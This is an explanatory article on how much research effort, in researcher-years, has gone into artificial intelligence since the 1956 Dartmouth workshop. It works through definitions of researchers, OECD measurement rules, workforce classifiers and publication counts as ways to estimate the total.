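# How much research effort has gone into artificial intelligence since 1956?

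## What is cumulative research effort, and why try to measure it?

Cumulative research effort in artificial intelligence (AI) is the total work researchers have done in the field since it began. Its unit is the researcher-year, which is one person doing research full time for a year, or the equivalent in part-time work by several people. No statistical office publishes this total, so anyone who wants it has to estimate it from indirect evidence.

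Most accounts date the field of artificial intelligence from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, and from the start one of its central aims was what people now call artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report by Tom Davidson for the funder Open Philanthropy, defined AGI as software that could match any person at nearly all kinds of mental work, at no greater cost than hiring someone to do it. No such software exists after about 70 years of work, but the field has grown so fast that most of the people who ever worked on it may have done so in the last 15 years. A forecaster who counts calendar years gives 1956, when the workshop's mailing list had 47 names, as much weight as 2025, while one who counts researcher-years gives it almost none. The two counts are different evidence, and they can support different views of how hard AGI is to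 build.

### The Dartmouth workshop and the start date

Four people organised the workshop: John McCarthy, then an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth; Marvin Minsky, a junior fellow at Harvard; Nathaniel Rochester, who managed information research at IBM; and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, the founder of information theory. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), they asked for "a 2 month, 10 man study", which comes to 20 person-months, or one and two-thirds researcher-years. They conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on some part of this in one summer.

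The Rockefeller Foundation gave the Dartmouth summer project $7,500 of the $15,000 its organisers wanted, and by the time the money came most of the invitees had other plans, as McCarthy recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987). Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956* reconstructs the attendance, mainly from notes that two participants kept. The organisers had expected 11 people. Ray Solomonoff, one of the note-takers, listed 20 who came, but only he, Minsky and McCarthy stayed for the whole project, which lasted about eight weeks. Between three and about eight people turned up on a given day, which makes the total effort roughly 24 to 64 person-weeks, or between half a researcher-year and one and a quarter. The participants mostly carried on with their own projects.

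The year 1956 serves as the start date because the workshop gave the subject a name and an identity, not because a great deal of research was done then. In *The Dartmouth Workshop* (2006), McCarthy thought the main result was the concept of AI as a branch of science, which inspired many people to pursue it in their own ways. Dartmouth College still dated the field's launch to that summer when it held a 70th-anniversary conference, *What Must Remain Human?*, in October 2026. Not everyone accepts this convention, and Grace Solomonoff quotes a dismissal of the workshop as "a piece of AI mythology".

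The convention leaves out much earlier work. Before 1956, research on thinking machines was often called cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in animals and machines, and McCarthy picked a new name partly to keep his distance from it. The historian Ronald Kline's *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2011) uses unpublished archives to trace the tangled relations between these fields in the 1950s. Work on neural networks, which are systems of simplified artificial neurons, also began before 1956. The 1955 proposal mentions "considerable theoretical and experimental work" on them by half a dozen people and groups, and Minsky had helped to build a small learning machine of this kind in 1950. Even continuous work on AI using computers began in 1954, by McCarthy's account, with Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who later brought a theorem-proving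 program to Dartmouth.

Other start dates are defensible. Davidson uses 1956 for most purposes but also considers 1945, for the first digital computer; about 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols; and 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. The choice greatly changes a count of calendar years, which in 2026 is 81, 376 or 26 instead of 70, but it has much less effect on a sum of researcher-years. If 50 people had worked full time on thinking machines every year from 1945 to 1955, which is probably a generous assumption, they would add 550 researcher-years to a total that is in the tens of thousands by any reasonable estimate.

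### Headcount, full-time equivalent, flow and stock

The Dartmouth summer also illustrates the difference between headcount and full-time equivalent (FTE), which causes trouble in every later period. Headcount is the number of people active in a given year, whatever share of their time goes to research. FTE is headcount multiplied by the share of working time those people spend on research. A professor who does research two days a week and teaches the other three counts as one person in the headcount and 0.4 in the FTE. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international handbook for statistics on research and development, treats the two as separate measures. UNESCO's *Goal 9*, which documents a United Nations indicator of researchers per million inhabitants, uses the manual's definition of FTE, which is the hours actually spent on research and development divided by the hours conventionally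 worked in the same period.

In a young field, headcount and full-time equivalent (FTE) can differ widely. McCarthy judged that Newell deserved to be called the first computer-based AI professional, because the others who had written papers were not doing AI full time. McCarthy's own interest began in 1949 but stayed part-time until 1955. A headcount for 1954 would include all of them, whereas an FTE figure would count Newell as one and each of the handful of others as a fraction. The same manual defines researchers as professionals engaged in the conception or creation of new knowledge, and it is debatable whether many people at today's AI companies fit that definition.

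UNESCO collects full-time-equivalent (FTE) counts of researchers from national surveys, but these go back only to 1981 and are broken down by field of science, which is too coarse to isolate AI.

An FTE figure for one year is a flow. If 10,000 people do research full time during 2026, the field performs 10,000 researcher-years of work that year. Cumulative effort is a stock, the sum of these yearly flows since the start date. A field can have 10,000 researchers today and a cumulative effort of 100,000 researcher-years, in which case confusing the two figures would cause a tenfold error.

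### From present size to accumulated total

Nobody has a complete list of the yearly flows. There is a shortcut, however, for a field that has grown at a steady rate for a long time. Let r be the number of researchers today, in full-time equivalents, and let g be the continuous growth rate per year. (With headcount for r the result is person-years of activity, which still need multiplying by the share of time spent on research.) Then s years ago the field had r·e^(−gs) researchers. Adding up the whole past means integrating over s from zero to infinity:

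total = ∫ r·e^(−gs) ds = r/g

If a field has always grown at a constant rate g, its accumulated total is today's size divided by g. For a field that began T years ago, the total is that figure times (1 − e^(−gT)). With T at 70 years and g at 10% a year, this lowers the total by less than 0.1%.

If a field has 10,000 full-time researchers and has grown at 10% a year, they and their predecessors have done about 10,000 / 0.10 = 100,000 researcher-years of work. If it has grown at 25% a year, the total is about 10,000 / 0.25 = 40,000.

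| | 10% growth | 25% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers today | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Researchers 10 years ago | 3,700 | 820 |
| Researchers 20 years ago | 1,350 | 70 |
| Researcher-years to date | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Share of the total from the last 15 years | 78% | 98% |

The faster-growing field has the smaller total because both fields are the same size now, so it must have been smaller at every earlier date. At its present size, a field would need 1/g years to repeat all the work it has ever done, which is ten years for the slower field and four for the faster one. If two fields instead start in the same year with the same number of people, the faster one accumulates more work. It also ends up with far more researchers, so its accumulated work is small only relative to its current workforce.

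The historian Derek de Solla Price used the same arithmetic for science in general. In 1961 he estimated that the number of scientists doubled about every 15 years, and concluded that "80 to 90%" of all the scientists who had ever lived were still alive. Three doublings take 45 years, so seven-eighths of the total belongs to the last 45 years. A field that grows 10% a year doubles in about seven years, or a little over twice in 15 years, so a field founded in 1956 can have done more than three-quarters of its work since 2011.

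The growth rate also determines how much a late start date matters. With steady growth of 10% a year, starting the count in 2000 leaves out 44 of the 70 calendar years but only about 7% of the researcher-years.

AI has grown unevenly, with slumps and then faster growth after 2012. The formula still works fairly well if g is the growth rate over the period when most of the work took place. For example, a field might grow at 10% a year for decades, then at 25% for the last ten years, and now have 10,000 researchers. When the rate changed, it would have had about 820 researchers and 8,200 researcher-years of past work. The last ten years would have added about 36,700, for a total of roughly 45,000. The formula gives 40,000 with the recent rate and 100,000 with the older one.

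The larger difficulty is that g itself is uncertain. Davidson found no source that directly reported growth in the number of AI researchers, and the closest ones suggested anything from 3% to 21% a year. With 10,000 researchers today and a start in 1956, those rates imply about 290,000 and 48,000 researcher-years respectively, a sixfold difference. But growth cannot have averaged 3% over the whole period. That would mean the field already had about 1,200 researchers in 1956, when McCarthy's list had 47 names, including people who were merely interested. Getting from 47 to 10,000 in 70 years takes average growth of nearly 8%. The list was not a full count, but for 3% to be right, the true number would have to be about 25 times larger.

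### Who wants the number

Forecasters are the main users of these estimates. Davidson imagines someone isolated since 1956 who has received only yearly updates on the inputs to AI research, such as researcher-years and computing power, and the news that nobody had built AGI yet, and asks what chance that person should give to AGI arriving by some later year. This approach treats past research as a series of failed trials, so the forecaster needs to know how much of it there was.

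Luke Muehlhauser and Jonah Sinick had made a similar case some years earlier, in a survey of the field's size for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the safety of AGI. They considered funding, computing power and "quality-adjusted researcher years" more relevant inputs to progress than calendar years. Adjusting for quality makes sense, since a year of a beginner's work may not contribute as much as a year of a leading scientist's, but their own measures mostly captured quantity. They also had a practical reason to measure the field, because if a few funders or research groups accounted for most of the work, people who wanted to influence the field could approach those groups and funders.

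Economists also measure research effort to find out whether research yields less per person than it used to. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, whose work Davidson relies on, estimated that the effective number of researchers in the United States grew 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014. Technology improved at a roughly constant rate over those decades, so each researcher contributed a smaller share of each year's improvement. Sinick and Muehlhauser list other signs of this decline, including fewer patents per researcher and longer training. Running this test on AI requires researcher numbers for the field's early decades as well as for the present.

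No direct count of those numbers exists, so the evidence consists of proxies such as papers, conference attendance, budgets, doctorates and company headcounts. Each proxy has to be converted into a number of researchers using a factor such as papers or dollars per researcher, and any error in that factor carries over into the total.

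## Who counts as an AI researcher?

Anyone who converts papers or budgets into a number of researchers must first decide who counts as one, and that decision can change the answer more than any error in the data. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026) estimates that about 519,000 people in the United States develop AI systems. The paper comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and its estimate rises to nearly 28 million when it applies CSET's earlier definition of the AI workforce.

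### Choices that come before the data

The most obvious choice in counting AI researchers is which kinds of work to include. Inventing a new way to train a model is research, keeping the training software running is engineering, and drafting a contract with the finished model is use. Hardly anyone would call a lawyer who drafts contracts this way an AI researcher. The engineers are harder to classify, because nobody can train a large model without them.

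The borders of the field are also unclear. Most people now treat computer vision, speech recognition, language processing and robotics as branches of AI, but many who worked on them in earlier decades avoided the name. Statistics overlaps heavily with machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. According to *Statistics at a Crossroads* (2025), the two fields address essentially the same problems, but statisticians do not aim to imitate people or build autonomous learning systems. A count of AI researchers would therefore include many statisticians if it went by methods but hardly any if it went by aims.

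Chip designers contributed a great deal to AI without working on it. AlexNet, the image-recognition program whose success in 2012 set off the boom in neural networks, ran on graphics processors, which engineers had designed mainly for video games. But forecasters such as Davidson treat computing power as a separate input, so including chip designers among the researchers would count their contribution twice.

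Forecasters of AGI might prefer to count only work aimed at general intelligence, but applied strictly, that rule would exclude almost all work in some periods. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who later ran MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote in 1991 that nobody talked any more about replicating the full range of human intelligence, and that the field had retreated into specialised subproblems. The historian Thomas Haigh quotes this in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024). Brooks was arguing for a different approach and may have exaggerated, but clearly few people openly pursued AGI in 1991.

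Counting AI researchers in one country is easier than counting them worldwide, but it can miss important work. Haigh names four groups that developed neural networks while the technique was out of fashion, and only one, in New York, was in the United States. The others were in Toronto, Montreal and Lugano. The total also depends on whether it measures headcount or full-time equivalents, and whether it includes doctoral students, who do a large share of university research.

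### What the OECD counts as research

National statistical offices face some of these questions in every field, and they have had common answers since the OECD produced the first *Frascati Manual* in 1963. The 2015 edition defines research and experimental development (R&D) as creative and systematic work to increase the stock of knowledge and devise new applications of it. To count as R&D, an activity must aim at new findings, rest on original ideas, have an uncertain outcome, follow a plan and a budget, and lead to results that other people could use or reproduce. Inside a company, the findings must be new to the business and not already in use in the industry, so copying a competitor's product does not qualify.

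The definition covers basic research, applied research and experimental development, which uses existing knowledge to create new or better products and adds to that knowledge. This is broader than what a university scientist would usually call research, but it still excludes most programming. A software project qualifies only if completing it depends on a scientific or technological advance and its aim is to resolve a scientific or technological uncertainty. Developing new, more efficient algorithms based on new techniques therefore counts, but building business applications with known methods and existing tools does not.

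The OECD defines researchers as the people who create this new knowledge, and it identifies them by the work they do, not by job title, doctorate or seniority. Managers who plan the scientific side of a project count as researchers. People who write programs, run experiments or maintain equipment under a researcher's direction are technicians, who count as R&D personnel but not as researchers.

The manual also caps each person at one FTE a year, however long their hours. Under its guidelines, statistical offices should leave out people who spend less than a tenth of their working time on R&D, or about 20 working days a year. This cut-off also applies to headcounts, because including many occasional contributors could greatly inflate them.

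None of this determines which research counts as AI. The OECD's list of research fields has entries for computer and information sciences and for electrical, electronic and information engineering, but none for artificial intelligence.

### Five hard cases

Whether an engineer who worked on expert systems in 1985 counts as a researcher depends on the work. These programs apply hand-written rules drawn from human specialists. The OECD counts developing tools such as expert systems as applied research, so an engineer who designed a new way for these programs to reason was doing R&D. An engineer who interviewed a bank's loan officers and typed their rules into software the bank had bought was building a business application with an existing tool, which is not R&D. Many jobs probably combined the two, especially while the technique was new to most industries. A fair count would include some fraction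 of these engineers' time, and the fraction chosen affects the count for the 1980s a good deal.

A speech-recognition researcher who avoided the term "AI" in 1995 was clearly a researcher, but it is less clear whether their field was AI. Institutions had disagreed about this for years. Haigh points out that in the 1970s the US military's research agency, ARPA, classed its speech-recognition programme as artificial intelligence, while IBM did not think of its own speech group that way. The IBM group trained statistical models on large amounts of text instead of writing down rules of grammar, and later used the same techniques for machine translation. This work laid the groundwork for modern language processing, so it should be counted if research is classified by content. The OECD classifies research this way, based on the knowledge researchers draw on, the problems they study and the methods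 they use.

When a radiologist publishes a deep-learning paper, the time spent on the paper is R&D, but the time spent reading patients' scans is medical care. If the paper took two weeks of the year, the radiologist falls below the one-tenth cut-off and counts in neither the headcount nor the FTE figure. Above the cut-off, the research still has to be classified as AI or medicine. A new kind of neural network would be a contribution to AI, whereas a test of an existing network on chest X-rays is better described as medical research.

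*Oil & Water?* (2024) classed nearly 9% of papers across 20 scientific fields in 2022 as engaged with AI, after roughly fourteenfold growth since 1985. Many of those papers probably apply existing methods. Counting all their authors as AI researchers would measure how far AI has spread through science more than how much research has gone into AI itself. Any count of papers therefore depends on the classifier used to select them.

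An engineer who runs a training cluster in 2025 looks after the thousands of linked chips on which a company trains its models. The OECD classes operating and maintaining equipment for a research project as a technician's work. But if the engineer works out a new way to keep a training run going when chips fail, that work could meet all five criteria, and the engineer would count as a researcher for those hours. Routine work on machines that serve paying customers does not count as R&D.

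The OECD counts doctoral students engaged in R&D as researchers but excludes the hours they teach, so a student who teaches half time adds one to the headcount and 0.5 to the full-time equivalent (FTE) figure. Statistical offices normally include students who receive a salary or grant for their research, but they have some discretion over those who receive neither.

### From 28 million to 519,000

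CSET's earlier definition comes from *The U.S. AI Workforce*, in which Gehlhaus and Mutis (2021) set out to count the people who worked on AI or could do so with a little extra training. They searched the US government's descriptions of occupations for words such as "software" and "modeling", reviewed the matches by hand, and chose 54 occupations. They then counted everyone in those occupations, a total of 14 million workers in 2018, or about 9% of all employed people. About 4.8 million were in core technical occupations such as software engineering. The rest ranged from people who might retrain for technical work to compliance officers and marketing staff. Gehlhaus and Mutis knew that many of these people did not work on AI, and meant the figure to show the size of the pool of potential talent.

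Rathinam and Kinoshita wanted to count only the people who build AI. For each job, their experts asked whether it directly contributes to the technical development of AI systems, and whether it requires technical AI knowledge and skills. The answers combine as follows:

| Directly contributes to AI development? | Requires AI skills: yes | Requires AI skills: maybe | Requires AI skills: no |
|---|---|---|---|
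| Yes | counted | counted | counted |
| Maybe | counted | not counted | not counted |
| No | not counted | not counted | not counted |

Their written definition requires both specialised skills and a direct contribution, but under the matrix a direct contribution is enough. An earlier CSET post, *Defining the AI Workforce* (2026), counts a project manager on a technical AI team, for example. A cloud database administrator does not count, because that job supports computing in general. An "AI system" can be a model or an application that uses one, so a programmer who builds a customer-service tool on top of another company's model would probably count too. The OECD's test for software would usually exclude that programmer.

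Nobody could answer these questions by hand for hundreds of millions of jobs, so Rathinam and Kinoshita trained a classifier on job postings. Experts first labelled 1,023 postings, of which 230 were for AI development. The researchers then wrote more than 60 rules of thumb for labelling others. Some rules looked for keywords. The phrase "build machine learning pipelines" pointed to AI development, for example, and the job title "attorney" pointed away from it. Other rules used a language model to judge the job's main duties. Software combined the results, based on where the rules agreed and disagreed, and gave each of 50,000 postings a provisional label. The researchers used these labels to train a simple statistical model, which they ran on 484.6 million US postings from January 2010 to February 2026. It picked out about 1.6 million, compared with 80 million for CSET's old method.

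In a test on 108 postings that the researchers had labelled by hand, the classifier found 43 of the 45 AI development jobs and wrongly accepted 7 of the other 63, or one in nine. That is a good result, but the test was small and its error rates cannot apply to the whole database. If the classifier had wrongly accepted one in nine of all ordinary postings, it would have picked out more than a tenth of the database, but it picked out 0.3%. The test postings must have been harder to sort than typical ones, probably because the researchers deliberately drew some of them from postings that mention AI or machine learning. The share of mistakes among the 1.6 million is therefore unknown.

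The researchers also estimated how many people already worked in AI development, since postings only show whom employers want to hire. For each occupation, they multiplied the share of postings that were for AI development by the number of people employed. About 52% of postings for data scientists were for AI development, so 100,000 data scientists would count as 52,000 AI development workers. The total across all occupations was 519,000 people in March 2026, or about 0.3% of US employment.

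Rathinam and Kinoshita acknowledge that nobody has directly tested this step for AI jobs. A company moving into AI advertises more AI jobs than it already has, which would make the estimate too high. The employment data come mostly from online profiles and miss people who have none, although this is probably a small problem for such a technical workforce. CSET's earlier post also describes the usual weaknesses of job postings. Employers do not advertise every job, sometimes advertise jobs they do not mean to fill, and may copy requirements from a template.

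The new definition lowers the number of workers by a factor of about 54 and the number of postings by a factor of 50. The main reason is that far more people could work on AI than do. The choice of data also matters, though less. The old definition gave 14 million workers with census data for 2018 and nearly 28 million with online profiles for 2026, and the number of people in those occupations is unlikely to have doubled in eight years.

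Even the lower figure, a headcount for one country at one date, covers more than researchers. It includes people who deploy systems that others designed, and managers make up a large part of it. The 519,000 would include about 52,000 full-time researchers if one in ten did research full time, and about 10,000 if one in 50 did. The study offers no basis for choosing between these figures.

### How the label moved

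Any definition is hard to apply consistently over 70 years, because researchers, companies and funders kept changing what they called AI. IBM's interest in AI cooled around 1960, according to a history from the National Academies Press, although its work on computer checkers and chess continued.

Neural networks dropped out of the field of AI and later came to dominate it. They were on the Dartmouth agenda, but Haigh found that AI textbooks had stopped covering them by the 1980s. Research continued in engineering schools and psychology departments, and many of those who worked on pattern recognition saw themselves as a separate community. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) describes how the "symbolic" camp, which programmed computers with explicit symbols and rules, long mocked and ostracised this work.

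The name "artificial intelligence" became a liability when the market for expert systems collapsed and an AI winter, a period of reduced funding and interest, began. In the 1980s companies had used the term "expert system" for almost any program that automated a complex process with rules. In the 1990s they sold the same idea as "business logic", and some corporate AI groups continued under other names. Haigh found no evidence that established AI professors left for other areas in large numbers, though grants became scarcer, which meant fewer openings for students and young researchers. Use of the AI label therefore probably fell more than the amount of research did.

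As late as 2011, when Michael Wooldridge was chairing the main European AI conference, he invited machine-learning specialists to join its programme committee, and few were interested. AlexNet won the ImageNet contest the following year, investors rushed into neural networks, and the AI label gradually spread to most of machine learning. According to *Statistics at a Crossroads*, people have begun to use "AI" broadly for data analysis and for decisions based on data.

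*A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) found that about 94% of the AI papers it identified on the preprint server arXiv dated from after 2012. Topics from computer vision and language processing grew quickly, while topics typical of arXiv's own AI category, where symbolic methods were more common, lost share. A count limited to that category would miss much of the boom, and one that included vision and language only after 2012 would exaggerate it.

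Relabelling can distort growth rates even when the latest figure is correct. Suppose that in 1995, 1,000 full-time researchers called their work AI and another 2,000 did similar work under other names, and that both groups then grew by 8% a year. By 2015 they would number about 14,900. If all of them called their work AI by then, a count by label would show growth of 13.5% a year, from 1,000 to 14,900. Dividing the field's size by its growth rate (r/g) would give a total of about 110,000 researcher-years, instead of the 186,000 given by the true rate of 8%.

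During an AI winter, people stop calling their work AI, so a count by label makes the slump look deeper than it was. A definition that is too wide or too narrow by the same factor every year does less harm, because it changes the total by that factor but not the growth rate or the share of the work done since 2012.

### Narrow, middle and broad definitions

Three nested definitions cover most of what people mean by the size of the field. All three are worldwide, use full-time equivalents (FTE), and include doctoral students for the hours they spend on research. They are based on the content of the work, whatever people called it at the time.

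The narrow definition covers research aimed at general methods, meaning ways of learning, reasoning or planning that should work on many problems. It includes work by researchers who did not have AGI in mind. It classifies work by the researchers' aim rather than by how useful the method later proved. IBM's statistical techniques turned out to be useful well beyond speech, but counting only the work that succeeded would leave out the failed attempts, which a forecaster wants to count.

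The middle definition covers all published or doctoral-level research in AI, including vision, speech, language and robotics. Unpublished company research counts if it is doctoral-level, whether or not the researcher has a doctorate. Statisticians and chip designers count only for the time they spend on AI research.

The broad definition adds all other technical development of AI. It is roughly CSET's definition of AI development work, applied to every country and every year since 1956. FTE here means the share of time people spend on this development, much of which is not research by the OECD's standard.

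| Case | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 engineer entering rules into an existing expert-system tool | no | no | yes |
| 1995 speech-recognition researcher | usually no | yes | yes |
| Radiologist with a deep-learning paper | usually no | if the AI method is new | for time spent building or training the network |
| 2025 engineer running a training cluster | usually no | for time spent devising new methods | yes |
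| Doctoral student in AI who teaches half time | 0.5 if the topic is a general method | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Counts of papers and doctorates are closest to the middle definition, and data on jobs are closest to the broad one. No regular statistics match the narrow definition, so an estimate of the narrow figure usually has to start from the middle one and assume what share of that research aimed at general methods.

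## What do papers and conference attendance show about the field's size?

AI researchers have published papers throughout the field's history, so papers offer one of the longest records of its growth. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) publishes yearly statistics on the field. Its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the number of AI papers at about 102,000 in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024. Converting papers into researcher-years requires three more numbers, and nobody has good measurements of them for AI as a whole.

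### From papers to people

The conversion starts with a headcount:

researchers = papers × authors per paper ÷ papers per author per year

Multiplying the number of papers published in a year by the average number of authors per paper gives the total number of author names. Someone who wrote three papers that year is counted three times, so dividing by the average number of papers per author gives the number of different people. Multiplying that number by the average share of working time they spend on AI research gives the year's FTE, or researcher-years.

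The values below for 2024 are plausible assumptions, apart from the number of papers.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers | 258,000 | 258,000 | 258,000 |
| Authors per paper | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Papers per author per year | 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| Headcount | 387,000 | 645,000 | 1,032,000 |
| Share of time spent on AI research | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| FTE | 77,000 | 258,000 | 619,000 |

No assumption differs from its middle value by more than a factor of two, but the resulting estimates range eightfold, from 0.3 to 2.4 researcher-years per paper.

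The true range is probably narrower, because people who publish one AI paper a year are likely to spend less of their time on AI than people who publish two or three. Pairing 1.25 papers a year with 20% of working time, and two papers with 60%, gives a range of 124,000 to 387,000 FTE.

Even the lowest figure, 77,000, is for a single year. The total for the whole history of AI could therefore be tens of thousands of researcher-years only under a much narrower definition than the one used for these paper counts.

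The number of papers each person writes gives some idea of how much time people spend on AI. *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2020) covers 116,813 AI papers posted on arXiv between 1993 and 2019. Of their 157,856 authors, only 18,897 (12%) had written more than five of the papers. Many of the others had barely had time to write more, since 46,097 people first appeared in 2019.

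The pattern is similar over a longer period and across computer science as a whole. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 and found 5.3 million authors, 30% of whom had only one paper. If the papers had three or four authors on average, authors wrote an average of only four or five papers each in 36 years. Most were evidently occasional contributors, which makes the lower shares of time in the table more likely. The number of authors may be too high, though. Lu and colleagues checked a sample for different people wrongly merged into one record, but they do not report checking for one person split across several.

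Stanford HAI also publishes a headcount from the data company Zeki, which identifies people outside China who have produced AI research, datasets or models. The figures for 21 countries in 2025 add up to about 523,000, including 220,520 in the United States. This total fits the range in the table, though adding China would raise it. Only 42% of those in the United States had a PhD, so a count of only people with doctorates would be much smaller.

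### Growth since 1965

In their 2014 survey of the field's size, Muehlhauser and Sinick took publication counts from Microsoft Academic Search, a database that no longer exists. Combined with the AI Index, these give a series that covers most of the field's history:

| Period | Growth in AI papers | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1965–1995 | at least doubled every five years | at least 15% |
| 1995–2010 | about 50% every five years | about 8% |
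| 2013–2024 | from 102,000 to 258,000 | about 9% |

The boom in neural networks that began in 2012 hardly shows in these rates. In percentage terms, the field's output grew more slowly than it had in the 1970s and 1980s. AI still grew much faster than science as a whole. Its share of all peer-reviewed papers rose from 1.3% in 2011 to 3.8% in 2019, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021).

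Working backwards from 2013 at these rates gives about 24,000 papers in 1995 and at most 370 in 1965. The total for 1965 to 2024 is then about 3.1 million. Roughly 65% of these papers date from 2013 or later, and 6% from before 1996.

If each paper took 0.3 to 2.4 researcher-years, 3.1 million papers would have taken between 0.9 million and 7.5 million researcher-years. The upper figure is almost certainly too high, because papers had fewer authors in earlier decades. The estimate is also rough because it combines two databases that define AI differently.

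Patents grew much faster than papers. Stanford HAI counted 3,866 AI patents granted worldwide in 2010 and 131,121 in 2024, an increase of about 29% a year. If the number of researchers had grown to its present size at that rate instead of 9% a year, the field's accumulated effort would be only about a third as large.

The number of researchers probably did not grow nearly this fast. China's share of AI patents rose from under 20% to 74% in about a decade, probably in large part because of local incentives to file. Patents outside China still grew by at least 17% a year, since their 2024 total was nearly nine times that of the whole world in 2010, but this may be because companies everywhere became keener to patent this kind of work.

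Counts from a single preprint server are misleading for a similar reason. The number of AI papers on arXiv rose from 5,478 in 2015 to 34,736 in 2020, about 45% a year. Part of that increase came from researchers who had previously published only in journals or at conferences and began posting their papers on arXiv as well.

### How the count depends on the classifier

Stanford HAI has changed its data sources and methods several times, and its totals for the same year have changed with them:

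| AI Index edition | 2010 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 162,444 | 334,497 | | | |
| 2023 | 200,000 | 496,010 | | | |
| 2024 | 88,000 | about 240,000 | 242,290 | | |
| 2025 | | | about 203,000 | 242,740 | |
| 2026 | | | | about 243,000 | 257,890 |

The figures marked "about" follow from the yearly growth rates in each edition, and those for the 2022 edition come from a summary in Popular Science.

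CSET supplied the data for Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* and added papers in Chinese, which it had not searched for in this way before. This probably explains much of the increase in the total for 2021, from 334,497 to 496,010. For the 2024 report, CSET changed its sources and how it classified papers. The total for 2021 fell by half, although it still covered papers in English and Chinese, and the number of conference papers for that year fell even more, from 85,094 to 31,629. Stanford HAI told readers only that the new figures "differ slightly" from those in the previous edition.

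For Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), the team switched to OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, and classified the papers itself. It counted only English-language papers that OpenAlex had labelled as computer science. Within the 2025 edition, the number of AI papers rose by 19.7% from 2022 to 2023, but comparing the 2024 edition's figure for 2022 with the 2025 edition's figure for 2023 would wrongly suggest that AI research had stopped growing.

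Growth over longer periods depends less on the method. Between 2010 and 2021, the annual number of papers grew by about 7% a year in the 2022 edition, 9% in the 2023 edition and 10% in the 2024 edition. But the editions' counts for 2021 differ by a factor of two. Dividing each edition's 2021 count by its growth rate (the r/g shortcut) gives a cumulative total of between 2.6 million and 6 million papers.

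Different classifiers give different estimates of AI's share of computer science papers, even when applied to the same database. Stanford HAI and Lu and colleagues both used OpenAlex, but Stanford HAI put the share at 40.9% in 2024, while Lu and colleagues put it at 40% in 2017 and above 55% in 2025. One extra year of growth cannot explain the gap between the 2024 and 2025 figures, because Stanford HAI's share hardly changed between 2023 and 2024.

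The difference must come mostly from the methods. Stanford HAI's software compares each paper's title and abstract with a list of about 15,000 computer science topics, of which 2,369 concern AI. It looks for exact matches and for words with related meanings, then filters out topics that do not fit. Lu and colleagues used the main topic that OpenAlex gives each paper, and sorted 184 of these topics by hand into AI, systems and theory. With only three groups, they may have put borderline subjects in AI more often. They also left out papers without an abstract.

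Stanford HAI's figures imply about 630,000 computer science papers in 2024. If 55% of them were about AI, there would be 347,000 AI papers instead of 258,000, and every estimate of the number of researchers based on that count would rise by a third.

Counts from older databases also depend on which fields are included. Microsoft Academic Search listed about 10% of computer science papers from 2005 to 2010 under artificial intelligence. Including machine learning, computer vision and language processing raises the share to about 20%.

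Stanford HAI counts only computer science publications, so it also excludes AI research in other fields. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at CSET, does not limit its count this way. Its report *The state of global AI research* counts about 1.2 million AI articles from 2017 to 2022, an average of 200,000 a year. The annual number grew by 121% over the period, or about 17% a year, which is nearly twice the long-run rate in the AI Index. Some of those articles probably fall outside the middle definition because they only apply existing methods.

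### What paper counts miss

Papers have more authors than they used to, so the number of researchers may have grown faster than the number of papers. If the average AI paper had two authors in 1980 and four in 2024, and each researcher appeared on the same number of papers per year, the number of researchers would have grown by twice the factor that papers did. That would add about 1.6 percentage points to the yearly growth rate. If each researcher instead appeared on twice as many papers per year, the number of researchers would have grown only as fast as the number of papers. When larger teams come with more papers per person, as they often do, an estimate that corrects only for team size will overstate growth.

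Gaps in the early record have the same effect. Much early AI research appeared in laboratory memos and technical reports, which databases cover poorly. Suppose Microsoft's database held 30% of the AI papers from 1965 and 90% of those from 1995. The true increase would then be about 21-fold instead of the 64-fold that the database shows, and growth would have been 11% a year instead of 15%. Slower growth implies more accumulated work for a field of the same present size.

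Unpublished company research is a more recent problem. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models that the research group Epoch AI identified in 2025, but they contributed only 11.5% of AI papers in 2024. Stanford HAI noted in its 2025 edition that many company labs were publishing less often or disclosing less. The number of company papers among each year's 100 most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024. Researchers who stopped publishing are still working, so papers understate the field's recent growth.

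This is hard to correct for using the published shares. Stanford HAI put academia's share of AI papers at 84.9% for 2023 and 68.1% for 2024, but a real fall that large in one year is very unlikely. The share of papers from unknown countries rose from 21% to 39% over the same period, which Stanford HAI attributed to changes in the coverage of its data. The apparent rise in industry's share, from 7.1% to 11.5%, may have the same cause.

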